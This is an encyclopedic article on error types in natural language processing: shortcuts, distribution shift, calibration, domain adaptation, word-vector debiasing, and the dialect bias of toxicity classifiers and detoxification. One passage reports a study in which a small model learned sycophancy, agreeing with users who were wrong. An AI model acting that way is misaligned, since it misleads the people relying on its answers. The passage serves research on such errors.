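# Errors in natural language processing systems and the side effects of fixing them

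## What counts as an error, and the kinds of error

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its systems sort, translate, write and respond to text. The simplest are classifiers, which assign a text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a film review positive or negative. At the other extreme, chatbots can reply to almost any message with text of their own. All these systems make mistakes. Many of the mistakes follow patterns, and fixing one kind can cause another.

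To build a classifier, developers collect texts, pay people to label them with the right answers, and set some aside. A learning program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers on the remaining texts (the training data) are mostly right. The developers then run the model on the texts they set aside, the held-out test set, and report the share of right answers as its accuracy. Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, which makes them "in-distribution", while texts from a different source are "out-of-distribution".

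Most systems now start from a large language model. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a model trained on hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no labels because the model learns by predicting words in a large general body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or behaviour. Users can also adapt the model without changing its parameters by writing a prompt, which describes the task and may include a few worked examples. A chatbot is typically a pretrained model that its developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

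### Errors and averages

A classifier makes an error when its label differs from the one people gave. Generated text is harder to judge. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that the field lacked a reliable measure for comparing an open-ended answer with an open-ended reference.

Training needs errors in the form of a number, the loss. Write x for a text, y for its right answer and θ for the model's parameters. The loss ℓ(x, y; θ) is low when the model's answer is close to y; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the standard account. The goal is a low expected error, the average loss over every text and answer that could turn up, each weighted by its probability p(x, y):

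E(θ) = Σ p(x, y) × ℓ(x, y; θ)

Nobody can compute this sum, because nobody has all the texts. Training therefore minimises the average over the n examples at hand:

Ê(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

An average of this kind carries almost no information about rare cases. Suppose the texts fall into k groups, with shares α₁ to αₖ and a separate expected error for each group. Then

E = α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + … + αₖEₖ

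and a group with a 1% share can add at most one percentage point to the total, however badly the model treats it. Take a site where 99 reviews in 100 are plain and one is sarcastic. Model A reads every plain review correctly and every sarcastic one wrongly, so its error is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%. Model B gets one review in a hundred wrong in both groups, and its error is also 1%. Both score 99% on an ordinary test. Their worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% for A and 99% for B. Minimising the average gives no preference to B.

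### Two rules that fit the same reviews

The computer scientist He He used a small example to show how training data can leave the task itself open. He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a conference talk, presented six film reviews. The three positive ones all end in an exclamation mark ("Definitely worth the watch!") and the three negative ones do not ("Boring as hell."). Two rules fit:

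- Answer "positive" if the review recommends the film.
- Answer "positive" if the review ends in "!".

The recommendation rule and the punctuation rule each label all six training reviews correctly, so the training loss is zero whichever one a model learns. A thousand more reviews of the same sort would not show which rule it learned, and neither would a held-out test set from the same source. Only reviews on which the rules disagree can show this. For example, the recommendation rule labels "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" negative, while the punctuation rule labels it positive.

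Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran that test on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt contained 16 reviews in which sentiment and final punctuation agreed, labelled "1" or "0" so that the label words gave no hint. On 1,200 reviews where the two disagreed, the base model followed sentiment 98.3% of the time, and a version with extra training on instructions did so 99.1% of the time. The examples in the prompt fit both rules equally well, so the preference presumably came from earlier training.

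Sentiment may be an easy case, though. When the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, the base model followed the word overlap between the sentences 69.5% of the time and the actual implication only 30.5%. In other experiments that He reported, an artificial cue predicted every label in the prompt, and GPT-3 models then did worse on reviews that broke this link than on reviews that fitted it. The difference was smaller when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of digits.

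Fine-tuning can teach a model the wrong rule. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews. They filtered the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all the others scored 0 to 2. On test reviews with the link reversed, the model was less accurate than one trained without the link. The researchers had tagged each review with its topics, which made the cue unusually easy to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered the same collection of reviews in a similar way, and its model also learned to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appeared. Weaker links of this kind occur in unfiltered data. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that in a well-known set of IMDB film reviews, the word "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, although many people also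 use the word in negative reviews.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text and the answer that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write it as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that label y is more or less common among texts with attribute a than among all texts. This formula alone is too broad, since the word "terrible" would satisfy it in any collection of reviews, even though it is real evidence of a negative opinion. They therefore search for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. Many such patterns are annotation artifacts, which come from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples.

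A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation and uses in place of the intended task. A spurious correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether models use such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the cue but keep the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. After training on MNLI, the pretrained model BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and its successor RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, they found correlations but no cue that the models exploited.

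Researchers do not agree on which features count as spurious. Wang and colleagues give the common definition, features that do not causally affect the label. The film title "Titanic" fits this definition because famous films tend to get good reviews, but the name does not make a review positive. The word "not" does affect the label, but "not means negative" is a bad rule. Neither feature is sufficient for predicting the label, so He counts both as spurious, but separates irrelevant features such as "Titanic" from necessary ones such as "not". A model should ignore "Titanic", but it needs "not" to read "not good" correctly.

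### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it processes in use. Michel sorts shifts by which part of the probability p(x, y) changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given text, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when people use a translation system trained mostly on news articles to translate social media comments.

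In label shift, the mix of answers p(y) changes, but texts with a given answer look the same as before. For example, a program might learn to sort customer messages into complaints and praise from equal numbers of each. Then a faulty product goes on sale, and nine in ten messages are complaints, worded much as before. A message that an angry customer and a happy one are equally likely to write now has a 90% probability of being a complaint, but the program still estimates 50%.

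In concept shift, the texts stay the same but p(y|x) changes. Michel's example is the word "queer", which some speakers use as an insult and others use as an ordinary description of themselves, so the right toxicity label for the same sentence depends on who wrote it.

Real shifts are often mixed. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) added two categories for studies that did not fit any of its three main types of shift.

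Shift also exposes many shortcuts. Suppose that 1% of reviews in the training data break the link between exclamation marks and praise. The punctuation rule then has an error of 1%, no worse than a model that gets 1% of reviews wrong whether or not the link holds. If the reviews come from a new site where 30% break the link, the punctuation rule has an error of 30%, while the other model still has an error of 1%. Only the shares α in the formula for the average have changed, not the models.

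### Calibration

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. If 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it makes 50 errors. If only 70 of the first hundred are right, it is overconfident on those answers by 20 percentage points. The average gap over all 200 answers, called the expected calibration error, is then 10 points.

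Calibration matters most when someone wants the model to abstain (decline to answer when unsure), but it can fail in the cases where abstention would be useful. Wang and colleagues cite 2019 evidence that models' estimates of their own uncertainty can degrade significantly under distribution shift. For example, if the punctuation rule always held in a model's training data, the model may apply it with near-total confidence on the new site.

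### The kinds of error

| Kind | Symptom | Usual cause | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed text | Accuracy falls on typos, dialects, new topics or later dates | Training text from too narrow a source | More varied training text; further training on the new kind |
| Shortcuts | High test scores, but wrong answers wherever a cue misleads | Spurious correlations in the training data | Examples that break the link, or more weight on them |
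| Unequal errors | More mistakes about, or worse stereotypes of, some groups of people | Too few examples from a group, or prejudice in the text | Balanced data; edits to the model; filters |
| Hallucination | Fluent statements that are false or that the source does not support | Gaps in the data; training that favours a plausible guess | Looking up documents; abstention |
| Unstable answers | A different answer after a harmless change to the prompt | Sensitivity to wording, order and format | Clearer instructions; pooling answers over several wordings |
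| Approval-seeking | Flattery, or agreement with a user who is wrong | Training on human approval, or on users who are always right | Examples in which the model corrects the user |

The rows of the table overlap. Unequal errors belong to what Gallegos and colleagues call social bias, but they can also come from changed text, as when a model is given a dialect that its training text lacked. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces hallucination to the data, the model and the prompt, so hallucination shares causes with most of the other rows. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) treats spurious correlations as one source of hallucination and argues that they also undermine the methods for detecting it.

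A model can also learn to seek approval as a shortcut. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer that was always correct. Agreeing with the user worked as well on these problems as checking the sum, and the trained model also agreed with users who were wrong. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

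### Where a fix can go, and what it can break

Gallegos and colleagues sort remedies for social bias by the stage at which they act, and the scheme also works for other errors. For the exclamation marks, it gives four options. Developers can change the data by adding angry reviews that end in "!". They can change the training by giving more weight to the few such reviews they already have. They can change how the trained model computes its answers, for instance by subtracting the component of its internal activations that tracks the punctuation. Or they can change how the model is used by sending doubtful answers to a person before anyone relies on them.

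In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) distinguish first-order from second-order risks. First-order risks are ways a system can fail because of choices in its design, data or construction. Second-order risks are the consequences of those failures in the world, such as injury, discrimination or loss of privacy. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes a minority dialect in a courtroom, the transcription error is a first-order failure and the resulting harm to the speaker is second-order.

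Some of the design choices on their list are meant to prevent errors. For example, developers may keep abuse out of the training data by deleting every text that contains a blocklisted word. This may also remove text in minority dialects and text that uses slurs a community has reclaimed, and so harm the people the developers meant to protect. Similarly, a training method that helps a model handle new subject areas may lower its accuracy on the original one. A side effect is an error that a fix for another error causes or makes worse. In Tan and colleagues' terms, a side effect is still a first-order failure because it comes from a design choice, and it can have second-order consequences.

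Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured how common side effects are for one family of fixes. They took ten language models of one to seven billion parameters and applied four techniques, each aimed at stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion. After each of the 160 experiments they tested the model on all four subjects. Their score was

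ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

where LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one, and SS the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, with 50 as the ideal. The score for the intended subject improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. On the other subjects it got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations.

The choice of measure explains part of this. The best technique succeeded in 72.5% of its runs when judged on SS alone, with any reduction for the intended subject counted as a success. ICAT also counts lost coherence, and LMS dropped by more than 20% in one run where stereotyping fell on an untargeted subject. The religion results come from only 78 test items, so some of the swings may be noise.

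## Until 2016: models fail on text unlike their training text

For many years, research on parsing English relied mostly on text from one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal. A parser works out the grammar of a sentence by bracketing its words into phrases. It learns to do this from a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have already bracketed. The standard treebank had about 40,000 sentences from the newspaper. Treebanks are expensive to make, so few other kinds of text had one.

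In *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, Gildea (2001) trained a parser on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on the Brown corpus, whose bracketed part is mostly fiction. The usual measure is the f-score, which combines the share of the parser's brackets that are correct with the share of the correct brackets it finds. The parser scored 86.4 on the Journal and 80.6 on Brown. Training on Brown instead gave 84.0 on Brown, and adding the Journal's sentences raised this only to 84.3.

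*Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reported a similar drop for a newer parser, from 89.7 on the Journal to 82.9 on Brown. The parser scored 74.0 on transcribed telephone conversations. Five years of work had improved parsers on both the Journal and Brown but had not narrowed the gap between the two.

Taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, had the same trouble. *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) trained one on the Journal and ran it on MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts. The tagger labelled 87.9% of words correctly, but only 68.4% of the words that were missing from its training data. In the phrase "with normal signal transduction", for example, it tagged "signal" as an adjective. Some of the errors occurred because 1.8% of the test words needed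 tags that the Journal data did not use.

Researchers call the kind of text with plentiful labels the source domain and the kind they want to process the target domain. Domain adaptation means making a model trained on the source domain work on the target domain. Satoshi Sekine argued in 1997 for building treebanks for many domains, but most researchers looked for cheaper methods.

### Weighting the training texts

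Importance weighting changes how much each training text counts. It assumes covariate shift, so only the mix of texts may change. Each text x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Multiplying the losses by these weights turns the source average into the target average, because p_source cancels:

Σ p_source(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p_target(x) × ℓ(x)

Suppose the training texts are 80% news and 20% reviews, and the target texts are 20% news and 80% reviews. News gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and reviews get 0.8/0.2 = 4. A model with an error rate of 5% on news and 30% on reviews has an unweighted training error of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Its weighted training error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%, which equals its error on the target texts.

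The weights become large when a kind of text is much rarer in one domain than in the other, as *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out. Suppose half of the target texts are recipes, but only one of 1,000 training texts is. That recipe gets a weight of 500 and every other text about 0.5, so half of the training loss depends on a single recipe. If its label is wrong, the training data has no other recipes to offset the error. Another sample of 1,000 texts from the same source would have a 37% chance of containing no recipes.

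The effective sample size puts a number on this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 250,250 ≈ 4

The weighted average is about as unstable as an average over four texts. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) notes that small effective samples are common when the data have many features, and text usually has tens of thousands. The weights must also be estimated, because nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, warn of high variance when the domains differ greatly and the weights are poorly estimated. If the source contains no recipes, weighting cannot correct for their absence. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which adaptation is impossible because the domains do not overlap and nothing else is known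 about them.

### Training on the model's own output

Unlabelled text is easy to get, and self-training uses a model to label it. McClosky and colleagues had their Journal parser propose 50 structures for each of 2.5 million sentences from the Los Angeles Times. A second model, the reranker, chose the best of the 50, and they retrained the parser on these choices together with the human-made brackets. On Brown, the reranker alone raised the f-score from 82.9 to 85.2, and adding self-training raised it to 87.8. A system trained on labelled Brown text reached 88.4, so the two techniques closed most of the gap without any labelled fiction. This is surprising, since the added text was also news. The researchers thought it helped the parser learn things that the small treebank hadn't taught it.

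Retraining a model on its own output can also reinforce its mistakes. A tagger that takes "signal" for an adjective would tag it that way throughout the new abstracts, and retraining on them would strengthen the error. McClosky and colleagues saw some small losses. When they added the parser's own analyses of Brown sentences to the Journal data, the f-score of the system with the reranker fell from 86.6 to 86.1, a drop they could not explain. When they started from labelled Brown text, adding 250,000 machine-parsed news sentences helped slightly, but with 500,000 the score fell from 88.1 to 87.8. They attributed this to the machine's analyses outweighing the more accurate human ones.

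### Finding words that behave alike

Structural correspondence learning, the method of Blitzer and colleagues, also uses unlabelled text, but does not trust the model's labels for it. It looks for words in the two domains that appear in similar surroundings. In the abstracts "signal" often comes before "required", "from" or "for", and so do "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" in the Journal. The labelled Journal text shows that those three are nouns, which suggests that "signal" is one too. The method has four steps:

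1. Choose "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains and behave the same way in each, such as "the next word is 'required'".
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other features whether the pivot is present. The text itself supplies the answers, so this needs no human labels. The classifier's weights show which features tend to occur with the pivot.
3. Collect all these weights in a matrix and compress it with singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. The result is a matrix θ that maps the original features x to a short list of shared features, θx.
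4. Train the tagger on the labelled source text, giving it both x and θx.

With 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain, accuracy on MEDLINE rose from 87.9% to 88.9%, and on unknown words from 68.4% to 72.0%. The gain is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of a few labelled sentences. A tagger trained on just 500 labelled MEDLINE sentences, with no Journal text, scored 94.5%. Combining those sentences with the Journal data and the shared features gave 96.1%. These results lend some support to Sekine's argument.

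### Feature augmentation and negative transfer

Adding source data to labelled target data can make a model worse on the target, an effect called negative transfer. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009; first published in 2007) gives an example. A tagger trained only on the Journal had an error rate of 12.02% on biomedical abstracts, and one trained only on a small set of labelled abstracts had 4.15%. Training on both gave 5.43%, because the Journal examples outnumbered those from the abstracts 84 to 1. Giving the Journal examples less weight brought the error back to 4.15%, which was no better than leaving out the million words of news.

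Daumé's alternative was to give the learning program three copies of every feature: one general, one for the source and one for the target. With x as the original feature vector and **0** as a vector of zeros of the same length, the new vectors are

Φ_source(x) = ⟨x, x, **0**⟩

Φ_target(x) = ⟨x, **0**, x⟩

Suppose the source is the Journal, the target is a set of computer hardware reviews, and there are only two features, "the word is *the*" and "the word is *monitor*". The vectors become

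| Word | Original | In the Journal | In a hardware review |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | ⟨1, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0⟩ |
| monitor | ⟨0, 1⟩ | ⟨0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0⟩ | ⟨0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1⟩ |

"The" is a determiner in both the Journal and the reviews, so the model can put its weight for "determiner" on the general copy, ⟨1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0⟩. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the Journal and a noun in the reviews. With the weights ⟨0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0⟩ for "verb" and ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1⟩ for "noun", the model can tag the word differently in each domain. An ordinary learning program finds these weights by itself, and the conversion took ten lines of code.

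On the biomedical abstracts, augmentation cut the error to 3.61%, the best of the eight methods that Daumé compared. But it did poorly on the separate sections of the Brown corpus. In one section, augmentation had an error of 4.89%, compared with 3.57% for a model trained only on the other domains and 3.14% for plain pooling. Daumé attributes this to the similarity of the domains, since in all these sections models trained on the plentiful source data did better than models trained on the scarce target data. Separating similar domains lowers accuracy and brings little benefit. A developer therefore has to know roughly how different the domains are before choosing between pooling and augmentation.

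### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained on the source can be expected to work on the target at all. For a classifier h from some class H (all linear classifiers, say), their answer is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

plus a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from a finite sample. The left side is the error on the target. On the right, ε_S(h) is the error on the source, which the developers can measure.

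The distance d depends on the class H. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree with each other on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Computing d requires no labels, and developers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The distance is about 0 if that classifier does no better than chance, and 2, its maximum, if it is always right.

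The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in H for which that sum is lowest. If λ is large, no classifier in H is good at both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce one that works on the target.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. On the target, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

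With a source error of 5%, a half-distance of 10 points and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. If the half-distance is 60 points, the limit is 69%, which is useless for a two-way choice because guessing gives an error of 50%. The half-distance can easily be this large, because a flexible class of models can tell almost any two kinds of text apart. A model may still do well when the limit is high, but the theory does not guarantee it. The other weakness is that nobody can measure λ without target labels, so developers usually assume that it is small.

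### Making the domains look the same

The bound suggests a method: change the features so that the domains become hard to tell apart, while keeping the source error low. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, did this with a network in three parts. The first turns the input into features, the second predicts the label from them, and the third predicts which domain the input came from. Training looks for features that minimise

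L_label − c × L_domain

where c sets the strength of the adaptation. The domain classifier meanwhile tries to make L_domain, its own loss, as small as possible. A "gradient reversal layer" makes this easy to program. It leaves the features unchanged on their way to the domain classifier, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back, so a change that would have helped to identify the domain becomes one that hides it.

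They tested the method on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, using 2,000 labelled reviews from one category and 2,000 unlabelled reviews from another. Compared with the same network without the domain classifier, accuracy rose for nine of the twelve pairs, stayed the same for one and fell for two. The average gain was 0.2 percentage points, much smaller than the gains on images. The best result was for DVDs to electronics, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.4%, and the worst was for books to electronics, where it fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. An older technique had improved accuracy on the same reviews while making the categories easier to tell apart, so smaller distances did not always go with better accuracy.

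*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates a deeper problem, using single numbers as inputs. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can separate them. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any rule that classifies a point correctly in one domain misclassifies it in the other, so a rule with 100% accuracy on the source has 0% on the target. The alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, and this cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

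Alignment is also bound to cause errors when the mix of answers changes. Suppose the program from the previous section that sorts customer messages is trained on half complaints and half praise, then used when nine in ten messages are complaints. If its features have the same distribution in both periods, it must label the same share of messages as complaints in both. A program that was perfect on the training messages would label 50% of the new messages as complaints, and so get at least 40% of them wrong. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. In their experiments on images of digits, accuracy on the target rose quickly at first and then slowly declined, even as accuracy on the source kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such alignment algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions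 differ.

### What remains in use

Pretrained models often lose less accuracy on a new kind of text because their training data already covered many kinds. Some of the older methods are still used alongside them in 2026, usually with safeguards.

For importance weighting, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mathematically justifies checking the effective sample size and clipping or tempering the weights. Clipping caps the weights, and tempering shrinks the largest ones, typically by raising every weight to a power below 1. In the recipe example, a cap of 20 raises the effective sample size from 4 to about 416, but it also cuts the recipe's share of the total weight from half to under 4%, although half of the target texts are still recipes. The average becomes stable but describes a different mix of texts from the one the system will process.

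Feature augmentation has lasted in two forms. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) adapted it to neural networks, using one set of weights shared across domains and a separate set for each domain. Many developers now customise language models in a similar way, by adding a small set of weights trained for each use to the shared pretrained ones. The original version still appears in biology. In *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024), Orouji, Liu, Korem and colleagues describe it as relatively easy to implement but advise caution with small datasets. Such datasets often have far more features than samples, and augmentation triples the number of features.

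## From 2016: errors that fall unequally on groups of people

The parsers and taggers in the previous section were trained on newspaper text from a narrow group of writers. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) describes the people who wrote such text as typically white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men. Taggers trained on their writing are significantly less accurate on text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities. A distribution shift therefore often causes more errors for particular groups of people.

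Hovy and Prabhumoye name five places where unequal errors can enter a system:

- The data can leave a group out, as the newspaper text did.
- The annotation can be wrong for a group. People who label tweets sometimes mistake friendly banter for hate speech because they do not know how the writer's community talks.
- The input representations, meaning the numbers that stand for words inside a system, can contain stereotypes. In one well-known set, "woman" is to "homemaker" as "man" is to "programmer".
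- The model can add a stereotype where the text has none. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but a translation program may turn a Turkish sentence about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". Most models always give an answer, even when the text does not contain the information.
- The research design can neglect whole languages. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, and about two-thirds of them had no treebank.

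A fix at one of these points does not change the others. Some of the earliest attempts changed the input representations, which many systems shared.

### Removing gender from word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and subtracting one vector from another captures some relations between words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles. In these vectors, man − woman ≈ king − queen, but also man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker.

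Analogies of this kind can overstate the bias. The usual procedure never returns a word from the question, so the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" cannot be "doctor". The original vectors gave "nurse". But the researchers also had more direct evidence. The occupations closest to "she" included nurse, receptionist and librarian, and an occupation's position between "she" and "he" had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped it was.

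Their remedy, called hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. Call it g, with length 1. One pair alone would be unreliable, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation.
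2. Neutralise every word w that is not gendered by definition. This means subtracting its component along g and rescaling the result to length 1:

   w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two differ only along g. A neutralised word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

The product w · g measures how far a word leans along the gender direction. Suppose each word has only two numbers, with g = (1, 0) and "nurse" = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · g = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6g leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1), which leans toward neither gender.

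Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 analogies that the vectors produced for "she" and "he". A majority called 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. For "he is to doctor as she is to ...", the debiased vectors gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that equalising has the side effect of removing useful differences between words. For example, people "grandfather" a regulation but don't "grandmother" one.

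Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hides the bias. Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes how close words are to one another. For example, suppose two words have a similarity (w · v) of 0.60 and each has a component of 0.3 along g. After neutralising, their similarity is

(0.60 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.56

So "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

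To measure this, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". A clustering program sorted the 1,000 vectors into two groups without being told which were which. The groups matched the original lean for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% after it. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% on the original vectors. A different method, which collects gender information in one coordinate during training so that developers can remove it, did little better, with the clusters matching for 85.6% of words and the classifier reaching 96.5% accuracy.

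The tests used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so they show the problem at its largest. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program for sorting job applications could still learn to prefer words from the male cluster. They did not build such a program, and Hovy and Prabhumoye think it is unclear how debiased vectors affect most practical tasks.

### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

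Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how these classifiers score African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of AAE understand as harmless.

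They examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled without knowing anything about the writers. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the first collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". The researchers trained a classifier on these labels. Among test tweets that workers had not called offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, the variety associated with white users. In the second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the false-alarm rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

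Overall accuracy did not reveal this. In the first collection, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). Crowd workers had labelled more than three-quarters of all the tweets "offensive", and an even larger share of the AAE tweets, so a classifier that leaned towards "offensive" on AAE usually matched their labels. But the workers may have misread harmless AAE as offensive, in which case the true false-alarm rate is higher than 46.3%.

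The pattern also appears in other collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

### Side effects of detoxification

Language models learn abuse from web pages in their training data, and developers have tried to stop it using toxicity classifiers and the labelled comments that train them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four such methods on OpenAI's GPT-2. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments. Another used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generated text. A third, called GeDi, combined the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least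 toxic.

Their main measure was perplexity, e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method that adjusted activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity on AAE tweets was about three times as high as on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's highest strength.

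Some of the increase is unrelated to dialect, because the methods learned from news-site comments but were tested on tweets. This mismatch cannot explain why the increase was larger for AAE tweets than for white-aligned tweets with the same meaning. The researchers attribute the difference to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, where AAE and identity words are associated with the label "toxic". Crowd workers who compared continuations of 100 half-tweets also rated the detoxified models lower on AAE prompts, especially for staying on topic.

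Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar effects in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch at DeepMind. They scored the training documents with Perspective and removed those that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. When given 25 attempts at a harmless prompt, the unfiltered model wrote something that Perspective scored as toxic 44% of the time, and the filtered model did so 17% of the time.

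The filtered model predicted text roughly as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering worsened predictions more for text about female actors than male ones, and more for AAE tweets than white-aligned ones. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other ethnic group tested. The filter therefore created a new gap there rather than widening an existing one.

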